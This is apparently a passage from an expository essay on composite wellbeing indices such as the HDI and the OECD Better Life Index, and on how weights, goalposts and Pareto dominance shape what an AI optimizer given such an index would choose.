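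Under the geometric mean, a gain of 0.01 raises the index less when the score is already higher, so the system spends where the cost of that gain multiplied by the current score is lowest. This product starts at 0.60 for health, 0.66 for income and 0.72 for education. The first 6 million goes to health, which brings its product up to 0.66. The system splits the next 12 million equally between health and income, which brings both products to 0.72, and splits the last 12 million equally among all three. If the cost of a 0.01 gain in health rises to 1.21 million, spending on health falls from 16 million to 7.6 million.

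This balance breaks down near a lower goalpost. Suppose income starts at 0.05 instead of 0.55, and raising it by 0.01 now costs 6 million, six times as much as for health. Cost times score is 0.30 for income and 0.60 for health, so the system spends the entire 30 million on income and raises it from 0.05 to 0.10. The same money could have raised health from 0.60 to 0.90, but doubling one score raises the geometric mean more than increasing another by half.

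Giving priority to a destitute economy may well be right, but how destitute it looks depends on where the designers set the lower goalpost for income. If they had set it lower by a fifth of the scale, the system would have spent nothing on income and divided the money between health and education. If any score is exactly zero, the whole index is zero, and a system that cannot afford to raise that score has no reason to prefer any use of the money over wasting it.

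### What a planner would buy

The budget examples treat income as something a government can buy directly, but in an actual economy income also has to pay for the schools and hospitals. *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning* (Engineer, King and Roy, 2005) models how a planner who maximized the HDI would divide a country's output among education, health and other consumption. In the model, better education and longer lives raise output. This other consumption must stay above a minimum, beyond which it no longer affects schooling or life expectancy.

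A planner that maximizes the Human Development Index (HDI) provably sets consumption at the required minimum. The HDI counts income as soon as the economy produces it, whatever people then do with it. A dollar spent on a school counts as income and also raises the education score, whereas a dollar a family spends on furniture counts only as income, so consumption above the minimum has no value to the planner. The original proof used the arithmetic mean of the HDI's components, but the same reasoning works for the geometric mean as long as schooling and life expectancy are below their caps.

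Changing the weight on income does not fix this. The weight has no effect on the plan if education and health do not affect output, and otherwise it only shifts spending between the two. In the published version (2008), Engineer and colleagues concluded that the income component does not secure resources for a decent standard of living, as intended. They suggested either dropping it or counting only the income left after spending on education and health. Engineer and King (2013), in *Maximizing human development*, found the same reduction in consumption in a growth model, along with too much investment in education or health, and proposed replacing income with consumption.

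Engineer and colleagues did see a benefit in the result. If the minimum is the same for everyone, everyone consumes the same amount, though it is the lowest amount the model allows. The 2005 model leaves out capital accumulation and people's incentives to work, so it does not predict what a real government would do. It does show that an optimizer can leave people no income to spend as they like, even when income has a third of the weight in the index.

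### HDI rank as a national target

Some governments have set targets for their HDI, usually for their rank. Engineer and colleagues cite a 2005 speech in which India's president urged the country to rise from 127th to 20th. In the 2025 table, which covers more countries, India was 130th.

*Wawasan Brunei 2035*, the long-term plan from Brunei's Department of Economic Planning and Statistics, includes such a target. Under the plan, Brunei will measure its quality of life by the HDI and aims to rank in the world's top ten. It also aims for a top-ten income per head. Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, cites the HDI commitment as an example of the index's influence on policy.

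In 2023, Brunei had met the income target but was far from the other target, a top-ten rank on the HDI. Its income of $75,827 a head was the ninth highest in the world and already above the HDI's cap, so more income would not raise its score. It ranked 60th on the HDI with 0.837, while Belgium, in tenth place, had 0.951. If Brunei raised life expectancy from 75.3 to 85 years and changed nothing else, its HDI would be 0.884, still outside the top 40. If it instead reached the maximum for both schooling indicators, its HDI would be 0.948, just short of the top ten. An optimizer with the HDI target would have to improve both health and schooling, and economic growth would help only by paying for those improvements.

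A rank is also a worse objective than the index itself, because it depends on what happens to other countries. A system that maximized Brunei's rank would gain as much from a fall in Belgium's HDI as from a rise in Brunei's. If its designers counted only a top-ten finish as success, 11th place and 60th would score the same, and the system might forgo improvements that could not lift Brunei into the top ten.

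Ranks can also change after they are published. The Star's *Human Development Index in East, South-East Asia region* (2024) reported that Brunei had fallen two places to 55th, with an HDI of 0.823 for 2022. A year later, UNDP revised the 2022 rank to 63rd and ranked Brunei 60th for 2023. Brunei had therefore risen three places on consistent data, although comparing the ranks as first published suggests a fall.

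Brunei's government pursues many aims, unlike an optimizer with one target. Its *Twelfth National Development Plan* (2024), from the Ministry of Finance and Economy, allocates 4.0 billion Brunei dollars to 305 projects and lists eight objectives for choosing them, including national security, trade and fiscal stability. The Star's *Sultan calls for unified efforts in final decade towards Wawasan Brunei 2035* (2025) reports that the government was also tracking progress with national performance indicators and its own index by 2025. The Star's *Ruler stresses strengthening Wawasan Brunei 2035 framework* (2026) reports that it was still revising the framework in April 2026 to keep it relevant. Officials can pursue a top-ten rank alongside these other aims because they can decide, case by case, how much the rank matters.

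## Who sets the weights: the OECD Better Life Index and its alternatives

UNDP chose equal weights for the HDI and then had to defend the trade-offs they implied between its components. The OECD instead let the public set the weights for its Better Life Index. It wrote "That's up to you!" on the index's website in answer to the question of which country ranks first.

### How ratings become a ranking

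The index covers 11 topics. Three are about material conditions, namely income, work and housing. The other eight are health, education, personal safety, the environment, community ties, civic engagement, the balance between work and free time, and how satisfied people are with their lives. The OECD updated it in 2025 and renamed some of them. According to the OECD's *Well-being data monitor*, users now rate each topic from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important"), starting from a default of 5. The index turns these ratings into weights by dividing each one by their sum:

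weight of a topic = rating of that topic / sum of all 11 ratings

If a user raises one topic to 10 and leaves the other ten at 5, that topic's weight is 10/60, or 16.7%. To give that topic more weight, the user has to lower the other ratings. Someone who rates everything 10 gets the same ranking as someone who rates everything 1 or never changes the defaults.

Each topic has one to three indicators, for a total of 24 across the index. The OECD scales each indicator from 0 to 1, reverses those that measure something bad, such as homicides, and takes a simple average within each topic. A country's total is the weighted arithmetic mean of its topic scores, so the index is fully compensatory. About 8% of the data are estimates that fill gaps. The OECD warns that different versions of the index are not comparable, so anyone who used a country's score as a target would need to keep to one version.

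UNDP fixes the HDI's goalposts in advance. Kasparian and Rolland (2012) pointed out in *OECD’s “Better life index”* that the first version of the Better Life Index instead used the worst and best results among the countries themselves. Mexico scored 0 for time devoted to leisure and personal care, although its people had only about two hours a week less than people in the best countries. A country's score could also change because of what happened in other countries, and two countries could even swap places when neither had changed.

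An AI system that scaled its options this way could change its choice because of an option it would never pick. Suppose the system rescales the four policies so that the worst score in each dimension becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. With equal weights, A gets 0.667 and C gets 0.444, so the system chooses A. Then a disastrous policy is added, with scores of 0 for health, 0 for education and 0.50 for income. This widens the range of health and education scores, so C's shortfalls there become smaller after rescaling. C rises to 0.778, A stays at 0.667, and the system switches to C.

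### What users chose and who they were

*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analyses the ratings that about 130,000 users shared with the OECD between May 2011 and December 2017, when the scale ran from 0 to 5. Users in OECD countries gave health the highest average weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. The other topics were well behind, with income ninth and civic engagement last.

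These users were unrepresentative of the public. The site had received more than eight million visits, so fewer than one visit in 50 led to a shared index. Of the users, 41% were women, 58% were under 35, and 10% were 55 or older. Balestra and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that most were highly educated, but had no data on this for the full sample. They also couldn't tell whether someone had submitted ratings more than once.

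Correcting for age and sex might not help. If women in some country are better educated than men, counting them more heavily would make the sample even less representative in education. The correction would probably not change the average weights much either. In 27,242 responses from 2014, men gave income a weight 0.64 percentage points higher than women did, and users over 55 gave the environment 1.24 points more than users under 25. Age, sex, region and conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in weights. People of the same age and sex therefore disagreed with one another far more than the groups differed on average, though some of that variation may come from careless clicking.

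The meaning of a rating is also unclear. Balestra and colleagues acknowledge that users never face a trade-off directly and may not realize that the index treats their ratings as relative. Suppose the only health indicator is life expectancy, which ranges from 74 to 84 years across the countries, and the only income indicator ranges from $20,000 to $60,000. A user who rates the two topics equally then implicitly values a year of life expectancy at $4,000 of income, because each is a tenth of its range. If a country with a life expectancy of 64 joins the index, that value falls to $2,000 without the user changing any ratings or seeing either figure.

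*Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the same objection to all methods that ask people only for weights. These methods don't ask them how to scale or combine the dimensions.

Other surveys present the choice more plainly. In one, described by Balestra and colleagues, readers of three Italian newspapers divided a notional 100 million euros among 11 aspects of wellbeing. Health came first there too, followed by education and work-life balance. This agreement is some evidence that the Better Life Index ratings reflect real priorities, but it covers only the order of the topics. An optimizer also needs a measure of how much more one topic matters than another.

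### How far weights can move a ranking

Kasparian and Rolland tested whether users could decide which country came first. They searched for the weights most favourable to each of the 34 countries in the original index, and found that 16 could be ranked first. When they allowed only whole-number ratings from 0 to 5, as on the website, the number fell to 10. Japan and Korea could come first with finely tuned weights, but could rank no higher than 12th and 13th with whole-number ratings.

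Kasparian and Rolland drew more than 430 million sets of weights at random. Canada came first in 47% of them, Australia in 39% and Sweden in 10%, and the other 13 possible winners shared the remaining 4%. In about half of all pairs of countries, the same country was ahead whatever the weights. In only 6% of pairs did each country lead about equally often. They concluded that the index has a built-in hierarchy of countries that users can do little to change.

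Random weights may exaggerate this. Drawing 11 weights independently almost never gives one topic more than a quarter of the total, but a real user may care mainly about one or two topics. The United States came first in only 0.6% of the draws, yet its most favorable weights gave it a lead of 2.2 points out of 10, larger than any other country could get with any weights.

Like the choice of mean, the weights matter more for policies with uneven scores than for most countries. In the four-policy example, a small change in the weight on income can change which policy the system chooses.

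### Where else weights can come from

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divides the methods for setting weights into data-driven and normative ones. It classes equal weighting as normative and calls it transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Fleurbaey traces the HDI's equal weights to a principle associated with Laplace, that things should be treated equally unless there is a reason to treat them differently. But the weights are equal only relative to the scales the designers chose, as with the HDI's goalposts.

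Experts, officials or participants in public consultations can also choose the weights. This makes the value judgements explicit and may make them more legitimate, but the High-Level Expert Group notes that the result depends on how the organizers frame the questions and whom they invite. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) adds that a weighted sum remains compensatory (high scores on some indicators can offset low scores on others) however democratically people choose its weights.

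Data-driven methods derive weights from patterns in the indicators. Principal component analysis, the best known, finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across countries. It gives more weight to indicators that move together and less to those that don't, which often include environmental quality. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues include it as a warning, because it shows "what varies most, not what matters most". It can also give an indicator a negative weight. If richer countries in the data have dirtier air, clean air may lower a country's score, and an AI system optimizing that index would be rewarded for pollution.

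The weights depend heavily on the method used to set them. *Optimizing data-driven weights in multidimensional indexes* (Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme, 2025) uses six methods to weight the same ten dimensions of wellbeing, mostly with 2013 survey data from EU countries. The table shows the weights, in percent, for five of the six methods and five of the ten dimensions.

| Dimension | Equal | Opinion survey | Regression | Random forest | Bayesian network |
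|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 46.9 |
| Material deprivation | 10 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 15.9 | 52.7 |
| Economic security | 10 | 21.1 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| Work satisfaction | 10 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Education | 10 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 0 |

The opinion survey weights reflect how many people voiced strong concern about each issue. The last three methods use people's reported life satisfaction. The regression estimates how strongly each dimension is associated with life satisfaction when the others stay the same. The random forest, a machine-learning method, measures how much each dimension helps to predict life satisfaction. The Bayesian network maps which variables seem to influence which, and gives more weight to dimensions with strong, short paths to life satisfaction.

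Ceriani and colleagues prefer the Bayesian network because it was the only method with all six properties they wanted, such as showing the direction of influence. They decided which methods had which properties by discussing them with ChatGPT and DeepSeek until all agreed, an unusual procedure. The network gives 99.6% of the weight to health and material deprivation. An optimizer using these weights could close every school without lowering the index, unless it also predicted the later effects on health and living standards.

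The regression has a similar problem. Education may get only 0.7% because much of its benefit comes through better health, work and income, which the regression counts separately. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that such coefficients show statistical association, not how much a dimension should count.

Another approach is to find out how much of one aspect of wellbeing people would give up for another. Economists can infer this from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, but many aspects of wellbeing are not bought or sold. They can also ask people to choose between hypothetical lives. The JRC warns that the answers may depend on the wording and order of the questions, since people may form their preferences as they answer, especially on matters they have rarely had to decide. Still, both methods provide information about trade-offs, which an optimizer needs.

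### Equivalent income

A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, with good health and good conditions in other respects, would leave them as well off by their own standards as they are now. Fleurbaey gives a general formula. Let *y* be the person's income, *d*ₖ their level in another dimension *k*, and *r*ₖ the reference level for that dimension:

equivalent income = *f*⁻¹[ *f*(*y*) + Σₖ (*w*ₖ/*w*ᵧ) × (*g*ₖ(*d*ₖ) − *g*ₖ(*r*ₖ)) ]

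The functions *f* and *g*ₖ put income and the other dimensions on suitable scales, and *f*⁻¹ converts the result back into money. Only the ratio of each weight to the weight on income matters. If a person is at the reference level in every other dimension, the sum is zero and equivalent income equals actual income.

The JRC's brief gives an example in which health is scored from 0 to 100, the reference level is 100, and people would give up 1,000 euros for each point of health. Someone with an income of 50,000 euros and a health score of 70 is 30 points short, so their equivalent income is 20,000 euros. Someone with an income of 40,000 euros and perfect health has an equivalent income of 40,000 euros and is better off.

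A fixed price per point of health can give poor people a negative equivalent income. For example, a person with an income of 10,000 and a health score of 70 would have an equivalent income of −20,000. If *f* is the logarithm and each point of health is instead worth about 2% of income, that person's equivalent income is about 5,500, and the equivalent income of the person with 50,000 is about 27,400.

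Equivalent income derives the exchange rate between dimensions of wellbeing from what people say or do, and the rate can differ from person to person. In the HDI, the rate is a by-product of the formula. Blanchet and Fleurbaey argue that equivalent income has a relatively strong ethical justification and is well suited to studying inequality.

The JRC illustrates the point about inequality with two societies of two people. In each, one person has an income of 50,000 euros and the other 40,000, and one has a health score of 70 and the other 100. The richer person is the less healthy one in the first society and the healthier one in the second. An index built on averages gives both societies the same score. But the equivalent incomes of the richer and poorer person are 20,000 and 40,000 euros in the first society, and 50,000 and 10,000 in the second. An optimizer given only the averages would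 have no reason to avoid turning the first society into the second.

The method's weak point is that the choice of reference level can change who ranks as better off. Suppose one person has an income of 50,000 euros and a health score of 70, and would pay 1,000 euros for each extra point of health. Another has an income of 55,000 euros and a health score of 50, but would pay only 500 euros per point. With a reference level of 100, the first person's equivalent income is 20,000 euros and the second's is 30,000. With a reference level of 70, the first person's is 50,000 and the second's is 45,000, so the ranking is reversed. Fleurbaey recommends a "good" or "normal" level of health as the reference, but people can disagree about what counts as normal. Critics also dislike putting a price on health, although the JRC notes that regulators already do so when they weigh the costs and benefits of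 chemical rules.

The second of the High-Level Expert Group's two illustrative headline indices uses this approach. Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig set out such an index in a 2026 paper that the group cites. It starts from household disposable income per head, raises it if inequality is below a reference level and lowers it if inequality is above. It then reduces the result for each other dimension in which the country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median. In outline:

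index = income per head × inequality factor × health factor × environment factor × …

For example, a country with an income of $40,000, an inequality factor of 1.05 and a health factor of 0.90 would score $37,800 before any further adjustments. The size of each adjustment should reflect people's preferences. The group says researchers already have estimates for life expectancy, but not yet for some other dimensions.

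An optimizer would treat the benchmark as a cap, like those in the HDI, and would give up any health above it for a small rise in income. To be used as an objective, the index would need to count gains above the benchmark.

Adjustments like these can greatly change how economies compare. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) reports that GDP per head grew by 25% in the United States and 17% in the EU between 2010 and 2023. Yet on the JRC's measure of income adjusted for life expectancy and inequality, the EU had overtaken the United States by 2022.

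### Life satisfaction as the single number

Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. If the average answer were the only measure of wellbeing, no one would have to set weights, because people weigh up the parts of their own lives when they answer. The Better Life Index includes life satisfaction alongside health, income and other topics, so it counts those topics twice if people's answers already reflect them. Fleurbaey calls the average cheap and easy to understand, and describes it as the most common example of a utilitarian measure.

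Some evidence suggests that life satisfaction reflects what people want. Balestra and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of respondents sought to maximize their subjective wellbeing, and experiments in which people chose the life with higher subjective wellbeing 61% to 65% of the time. These results make life satisfaction a good proxy but a doubtful sole objective, because many respondents knowingly chose something else, such as a better outcome for their families.

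The IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) objects that life satisfaction, like GDP, gives only a partial and possibly misleading picture. Answers may not be comparable, because two people with the same circumstances and preferences may use the scale differently, and because people adapt to hardship. Fleurbaey cites work by Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati on how the scale shifts over time. When people look back, they consistently say their lives have improved, although the scores they give at the time stay flat. Measured by these recalled improvements, life satisfaction in the United States has risen much as GDP has.

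A shifting scale is a more serious problem for an optimizer than for a statistician. If a system can raise the average either by improving people's lives or by lowering their expectations, the average alone gives it no reason to prefer improving their lives. An average also gives no priority to the worst off, because a one-point gain counts the same for a miserable person as for a contented one.

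### Giving the ratings to an AI system

Suppose the government in the four-policy example asks residents to rate health, education and income, and gives the results to its AI system. To keep things simple, suppose that everyone rates health and education equally. If *w* is the weight on income, the two leading policies score as follows:

A = 0.90 − 0.60*w*

C = 0.60 + 0.25*w*

A wins when *w* is below 0.30/0.85, or about 0.353, and C wins above that. If a resident rates all three dimensions 5, income has a weight of 0.333 and A wins. If the same resident rates income 6 instead, its weight rises to 0.375 and C wins. Few people could say with confidence whether income deserves a 5 or a 6.

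Suppose 60 of 100 residents give income a weight of 0.30 and the other 40 give it 0.50. The system could treat each resident's weights as a separate objective. This works well for private decisions, such as where to live, and engineers have trained language models whose users can adjust such weights. But a government can adopt only one policy. If the system counts each resident's best policy as a vote, policy A wins 60 to 40.

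The system could instead average the weights into a single objective, much as Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues did when they built a country index from the preferences of Better Life Index users. The average weight on income is 0.38, so the system chooses C, although most residents prefer A. This can be reasonable, because by their own scores the minority would lose more under A than the majority would lose under C. Averaging can also select a compromise that no resident would rank first, such as a hypothetical policy E with 0.75 for health, 0.75 for education and 0.62 for income.

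But averaging lets people gain influence by exaggerating. If 10 of the 60 residents who prefer A exaggerate by rating income 0, the average weight drops to 0.35 and A wins. The designers should also convert each person's ratings into weights before averaging them. Otherwise someone who rates everything 10 would count twice as much as someone who rates everything 5.

A cautious designer might avoid relying on any particular weights by telling the system to choose the policy whose worst score under any weights is highest. A policy scores worst when all the weight is on its weakest dimension, so this rule is equivalent to the minimum rule, and the system chooses B.

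The same 100 residents can thus get A, C or B, depending on how the system handles their ratings. B is an odd choice because A or C beats it under any set of weights, since a mix of 40% A and 60% C would score higher than B in every dimension. But B can fall short of a resident's favourite by at most 0.25, compared with 0.40 for C and 0.55 for A.

The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which weights the designers allow. If every dimension must have at least a quarter of the weight, C has the highest worst score, at 0.638. If the system considers only the weights that the 100 residents submitted, it again chooses C. But if a 101st resident rates only health above 0, C's worst score falls to 0.50 and the system switches to B, so one person with extreme views can decide the outcome of a rule meant to protect everyone.

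All three methods need a decision about whose ratings count. The Better Life Index accepted ratings from anyone who visited the site, including children, and could not detect duplicates. That did little harm when the ratings only changed a flower-shaped chart on a web page, but if a system used them to allocate a budget, anyone with a stake in the outcome would have a reason to submit ratings repeatedly. A government could limit the vote to residents, as it does in elections, but young children and people not yet born would still have no say in how much weight education or the environment gets.

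Ratings may also change in response to what the system does. Among users who answered a longer questionnaire, those more satisfied with their health, housing, jobs and several other parts of life gave those topics more weight. Balestra and colleagues' data cannot establish whether satisfaction causes people to value a topic more. If it does, and a system improved health and then asked for new ratings, people would give health even more weight, and topics the system had neglected would lose weight as conditions there got worse.

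## What an optimizer can conclude from a dashboard without weights

Policy B scores 0.05 higher than policy D on health, education and income, so anyone who wants more of all three will prefer B, whatever weights they use. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. An option is *undominated* if no other available option dominates it.

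Policies A, B and C are all undominated. Even D, which B dominates, is unranked against the other two, because it beats A on income and C on health. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a *partial order*. In an order diagram, a line runs down from each option to any option it dominates, and options with no downward path between them are unranked:

```
A     B     C
      |
      D
```

Dominance doesn't depend on how the designers scale the indicators. B beats D whether the indicators are measured in years of life and dollars or as scores between 0 and 1. Changing the goalposts or taking logarithms can't reverse this result, though a cap can turn a difference into a tie. Any composite index that rises whenever one of its dimensions improves will also rank B above D.

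The weakness of the dominance test is that the smallest loss on one indicator outweighs any gain on the others. Suppose a new policy scores 0.90 for health, 0.90 for education and 0.599 for income. It doesn't dominate policy B, which scores 0.600 for income. The designers could tell the system to ignore losses that small, but 100 such changes in a row could then lower the income score by 0.10 without any of them counting as a loss.

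### Why long dashboards settle less

Each added indicator is another on which an option might score higher than its alternative. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one particular option scores higher than another on all *d* indicators is 1 in 2ᵈ, which is 1 in 8 for three indicators and 1 in 2,048 for eleven.

Let *E*(*n*, *d*) be the expected number of undominated options among *n* options with *d* indicators. With one indicator, only the best option is undominated, so *E*(*n*, 1) = 1. For more indicators:

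*E*(*n*, *d*) = Σ *E*(*k*, *d* − 1) / *k*, summed over *k* from 1 to *n*

The formula follows from sorting the options from best to worst on one indicator. Only options higher up the list can dominate the *k*th option, so it is undominated if none of them beats it on all the remaining *d* − 1 indicators. Because the scores are random, each of the first *k* options is equally likely to be undominated by the others on those indicators, so the probability for the *k*th option is *E*(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k*. The formula adds up these probabilities for all the options. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives equivalent formulas for the probability that a single option is undominated.

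The table applies the formula to 38 options, as many as the OECD has members, and to a million.

| Indicators | Undominated out of 38 | Undominated out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 104 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 1,880 |
| 7 | 31.9 | 14,100 |
| 11 | 37.4 | 164,000 |

With eleven indicators, one for each topic in the Better Life Index, dominance eliminates on average fewer than one option from a set of 38. A system that searches a million options can discard most of them, but the remaining 164,000 are far too many to present to a minister.

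Ilienko and Jin (2026) calculated in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* how many indicators it takes before dominance eliminates almost no options. The threshold is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, or 10.5 indicators for 38 options. Doubling the number of options raises it by only two indicators. With 31 independent indicators, the number the UN expert group proposed, a system would need about 46,000 random options before it could expect to eliminate one.

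### Indicators that move together

Countries that do well on one indicator often do well on others, so real indicators are not independent. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) counted how many pairs of countries can be ranked by dominance in several well-known datasets, including the Index of Economic Freedom and three versions of the Environmental Performance Index. The three versions group the same data into two, six or ten components. The third column shows the result expected if scores were independent.

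| Dataset | Components | Ranked if independent | Actually ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 25% | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 50% | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 0.2% | 6.5% |

Dominance ranks far more pairs in the HDI than chance would, because health, education and income rise together. In the environmental index it ranks very few, even though the index has only six components. Foster and colleagues showed that the number of indicators does not by itself determine how many pairs dominance can rank. Adding an exact copy of an indicator changes nothing, but splitting an indicator into parts that rank some pairs differently makes dominance rarer.

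Kendall's tau measures agreement between two indicators as the share of pairs they rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Dominance ranks a pair only when all indicators agree, so with two indicators and no ties it ranks a share (1 + tau)/2 of all pairs. With more indicators, the two with the lowest tau set an upper limit. The lowest tau in the 2004 HDI data is 0.55, between health and education, so dominance could rank at most 78% of country pairs. If two indicators on a dashboard always move in opposite directions, such as income and clean air in a country whose growth depends on coal, dominance ranks no pairs.

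The HDI's 69.8% is a poor guide to what an optimizer will face, because much of it comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones. Among the ten countries with the highest HDI in 2004, dominance ranked only 4 of 45 pairs. A government's options are even more likely to conflict because they share a budget. If every option spends the whole budget, and more money for a dimension always raises that dimension's score and no other, then an option that scores higher than another on one dimension must score lower on at least one other. Dominance can still rule out wasteful options, and a large search will find many of them, but choosing among the rest requires trade-offs between dimensions.

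### Options that no weights select

If a designer searched for all the undominated options by running the system with many different weights and collecting the winners, the search would miss policy B.

The mixture of 40% A and 60% C from the previous section scores 0.66 for health, 0.78 for education and 0.63 for income, and it beats B under any weights. Its weighted sum is 40% of A's plus 60% of C's, so for each choice of weights, at least one of A and C must also beat B. B comes closest to winning with 58% of the weight on health, 42% on income and none on education, and even then it trails both A and C by 0.018.

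Options such as B are *unsupported*, and Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums generally find only supported options. The mixture of A and C may not be available. A government could adopt A in some regions and C in others, or draw lots between them, but each person would then live with either A's weak economy or C's poor health, so a cautious government may prefer B.

Austria was in the same position in the 2014 Better Life Index, where no country dominated it but no user of the website could have ranked it first. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, found that 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some weights, but that Austria could do no better than second, behind Switzerland. Under the weights that put Austria second, every country except Switzerland scored lower, so none of them dominated it. Switzerland didn't dominate it either, because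 Austria did better on community, civic engagement and safety.

Weighted sums also select some reachable options more often than others. If health and education have equal weights and the designer raises the weight on income from 0 to 1 in even steps, the system picks A until that weight reaches 0.35 and C after that. *SURF* (2026) proposes choosing the weights so that repeated runs spread their results evenly, and lists balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in language models as one use.

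Another method, the weighted Tchebycheff rule, can select unsupported options. It measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each indicator, here 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.40 for C, so the system chooses B. But the best available scores depend on which options are listed. Adding a policy that scores 1.00 on income and zero on the other indicators would raise B's largest shortfall to 0.40, the same as C's.

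*Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the Tchebycheff rule to improve the software that surrounds a language model and lets it work as an agent. On one benchmark, the search found only two undominated versions in its early rounds, and by the last round one version was best on both objectives, so the conflict between objectives is sometimes small.

### Rankings that hold over a range of weights

A designer can compromise between fixing the weights and using none by accepting a ranking only if it holds for every set of weights within some range. Foster and colleagues start from a set of weights, usually equal ones, and let them move up to a fraction *r* of the way towards putting all the weight on a single dimension. With three dimensions, equal starting weights and *r* = 0.25, each weight can be anywhere from a quarter to a half. The system needs to check only the three extreme cases, in which one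 dimension has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. Weighted sums change linearly with the weights, so a ranking that holds in all three cases also holds for every set of weights between them.

They also calculate the largest *r* at which a ranking survives. If one option leads by Δ₀ under the starting weights, and Δₘ is its biggest deficit on any single indicator, then:

*r*\* = Δ₀ / (Δ₀ + Δₘ)

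An option that dominates another has no deficit, so *r*\* is 1. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006, so a user of the published table could not have told the two leads apart. But *r*\* was 1 for Australia's lead and 0.14 for Ireland's, because Canadians lived longer than the Irish.

For the four policies, starting from equal weights, the results are:

| Ranking | Lead | Biggest deficit | *r*\* |
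|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.017 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| A over B | 0.067 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| C over B | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| A over D | 0.117 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| C over D | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B over D | 0.050 | 0 | 1.00 |

If people agree that every dimension deserves between a quarter and a half of the weight, the last four rankings hold (C and B tie when health has half the weight). The order diagram gains two links:

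```
A     C
|     |
|     B
 \   /
   D
```

The system can now narrow the choice to A and C but cannot choose between them, and A's lead over C is the most fragile in the table.

In the HDI data, the same range of weights raises the share of country pairs that can be ranked from 69.8% to 91.8%. Among the top ten countries, the number rises from 4 to 21 of 45 pairs. Seth and McGillivray instead assume that people have agreed on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, and test whether countries' HDI improvements over time hold throughout that range. This test is closer to an optimizer's task, which is to improve one country rather than rank many.

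A range is easier to agree on than an exact weight, but someone still has to set its limits. Unlike dominance, the method also depends on how the indicators are scaled, so a ranking that holds only for weights between a quarter and a half can change if the designers move a goalpost. And because the method uses weighted sums, it eliminates B whenever one rival beats B throughout the range, even if a government would have preferred a balanced result.

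### Showing people what is left

A system can also show people the undominated options and let them make the final choice. This is easy with three policies, but Ceyhan's test problems, which resemble choosing projects within a budget, had between about 60 and 4,900 undominated options on average. People therefore need a way to explore the options without seeing them all. In the reference-point method, they set a target level for each objective and the system looks for options near those targets. In NIMBUS, they look at one option and mark which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse.

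ParetoChat lets people make such requests in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into settings for an optimizer. In one example, a user chose a delivery plan without first stating an exchange rate between minutes and money. The user asked for a balanced plan and got one that cost 9,000 and took 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes, but the closest plan took 34 minutes and cost 25,000. The user objected to the cost, asked for something in between, and saved a plan that took 35 minutes and cost 14,000.

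ParetoChat still uses weights. It translated "balanced" into a weight of 50% on each objective, and a user who doesn't ask how it did so may never notice, although it displays its settings so that users can correct them.

Ceyhan compared the three methods by having a language model play the decision-maker, with a hidden formula for how much it valued each option. With ParetoChat, the model reviewed only five to seven options on average, against 9 to 25 with the other methods, but ParetoChat was less reliable at finding the best one. When the hidden formula was a weighted sum of three objectives, ParetoChat found the best option in 1 of 30 runs, compared with 7 for the reference-point method. ParetoChat's figure rose to 9 when Ceyhan told the model to continue for at least 15 rounds.

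These tests measure how well a method recovers a ranking that already exists. Ceyhan acknowledges that real people may have incomplete preferences and may change them as they learn what is possible. If so, there may be no best option for the method to find.

### Fleurbaey and Sen on complete rankings

Fleurbaey's argument that consistent decisions from a dashboard amount to an implicit index depends on what "consistent" means. Choice theorists commonly require that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice. If a system picks C from A, B and C, it must also pick C from A and C alone. A system that always picks exactly one option and meets this condition cannot go in circles, so its choices form a complete ranking. For such a system Fleurbaey is right, at least with a finite list of options. (With a continuous range, a rule that puts health strictly first and uses income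 only to break ties is complete and consistent, but no numerical function represents it.)

A consistent ranking need not reflect any judgement about wellbeing. A system that picks the undominated policy whose letter comes first in the alphabet will consistently rank A above B, B above C and C above D, but its implicit index measures only alphabetical order. A ranking also need not come from weights. If officials choose B, an engineer who tries to infer their weights will find that none fit.

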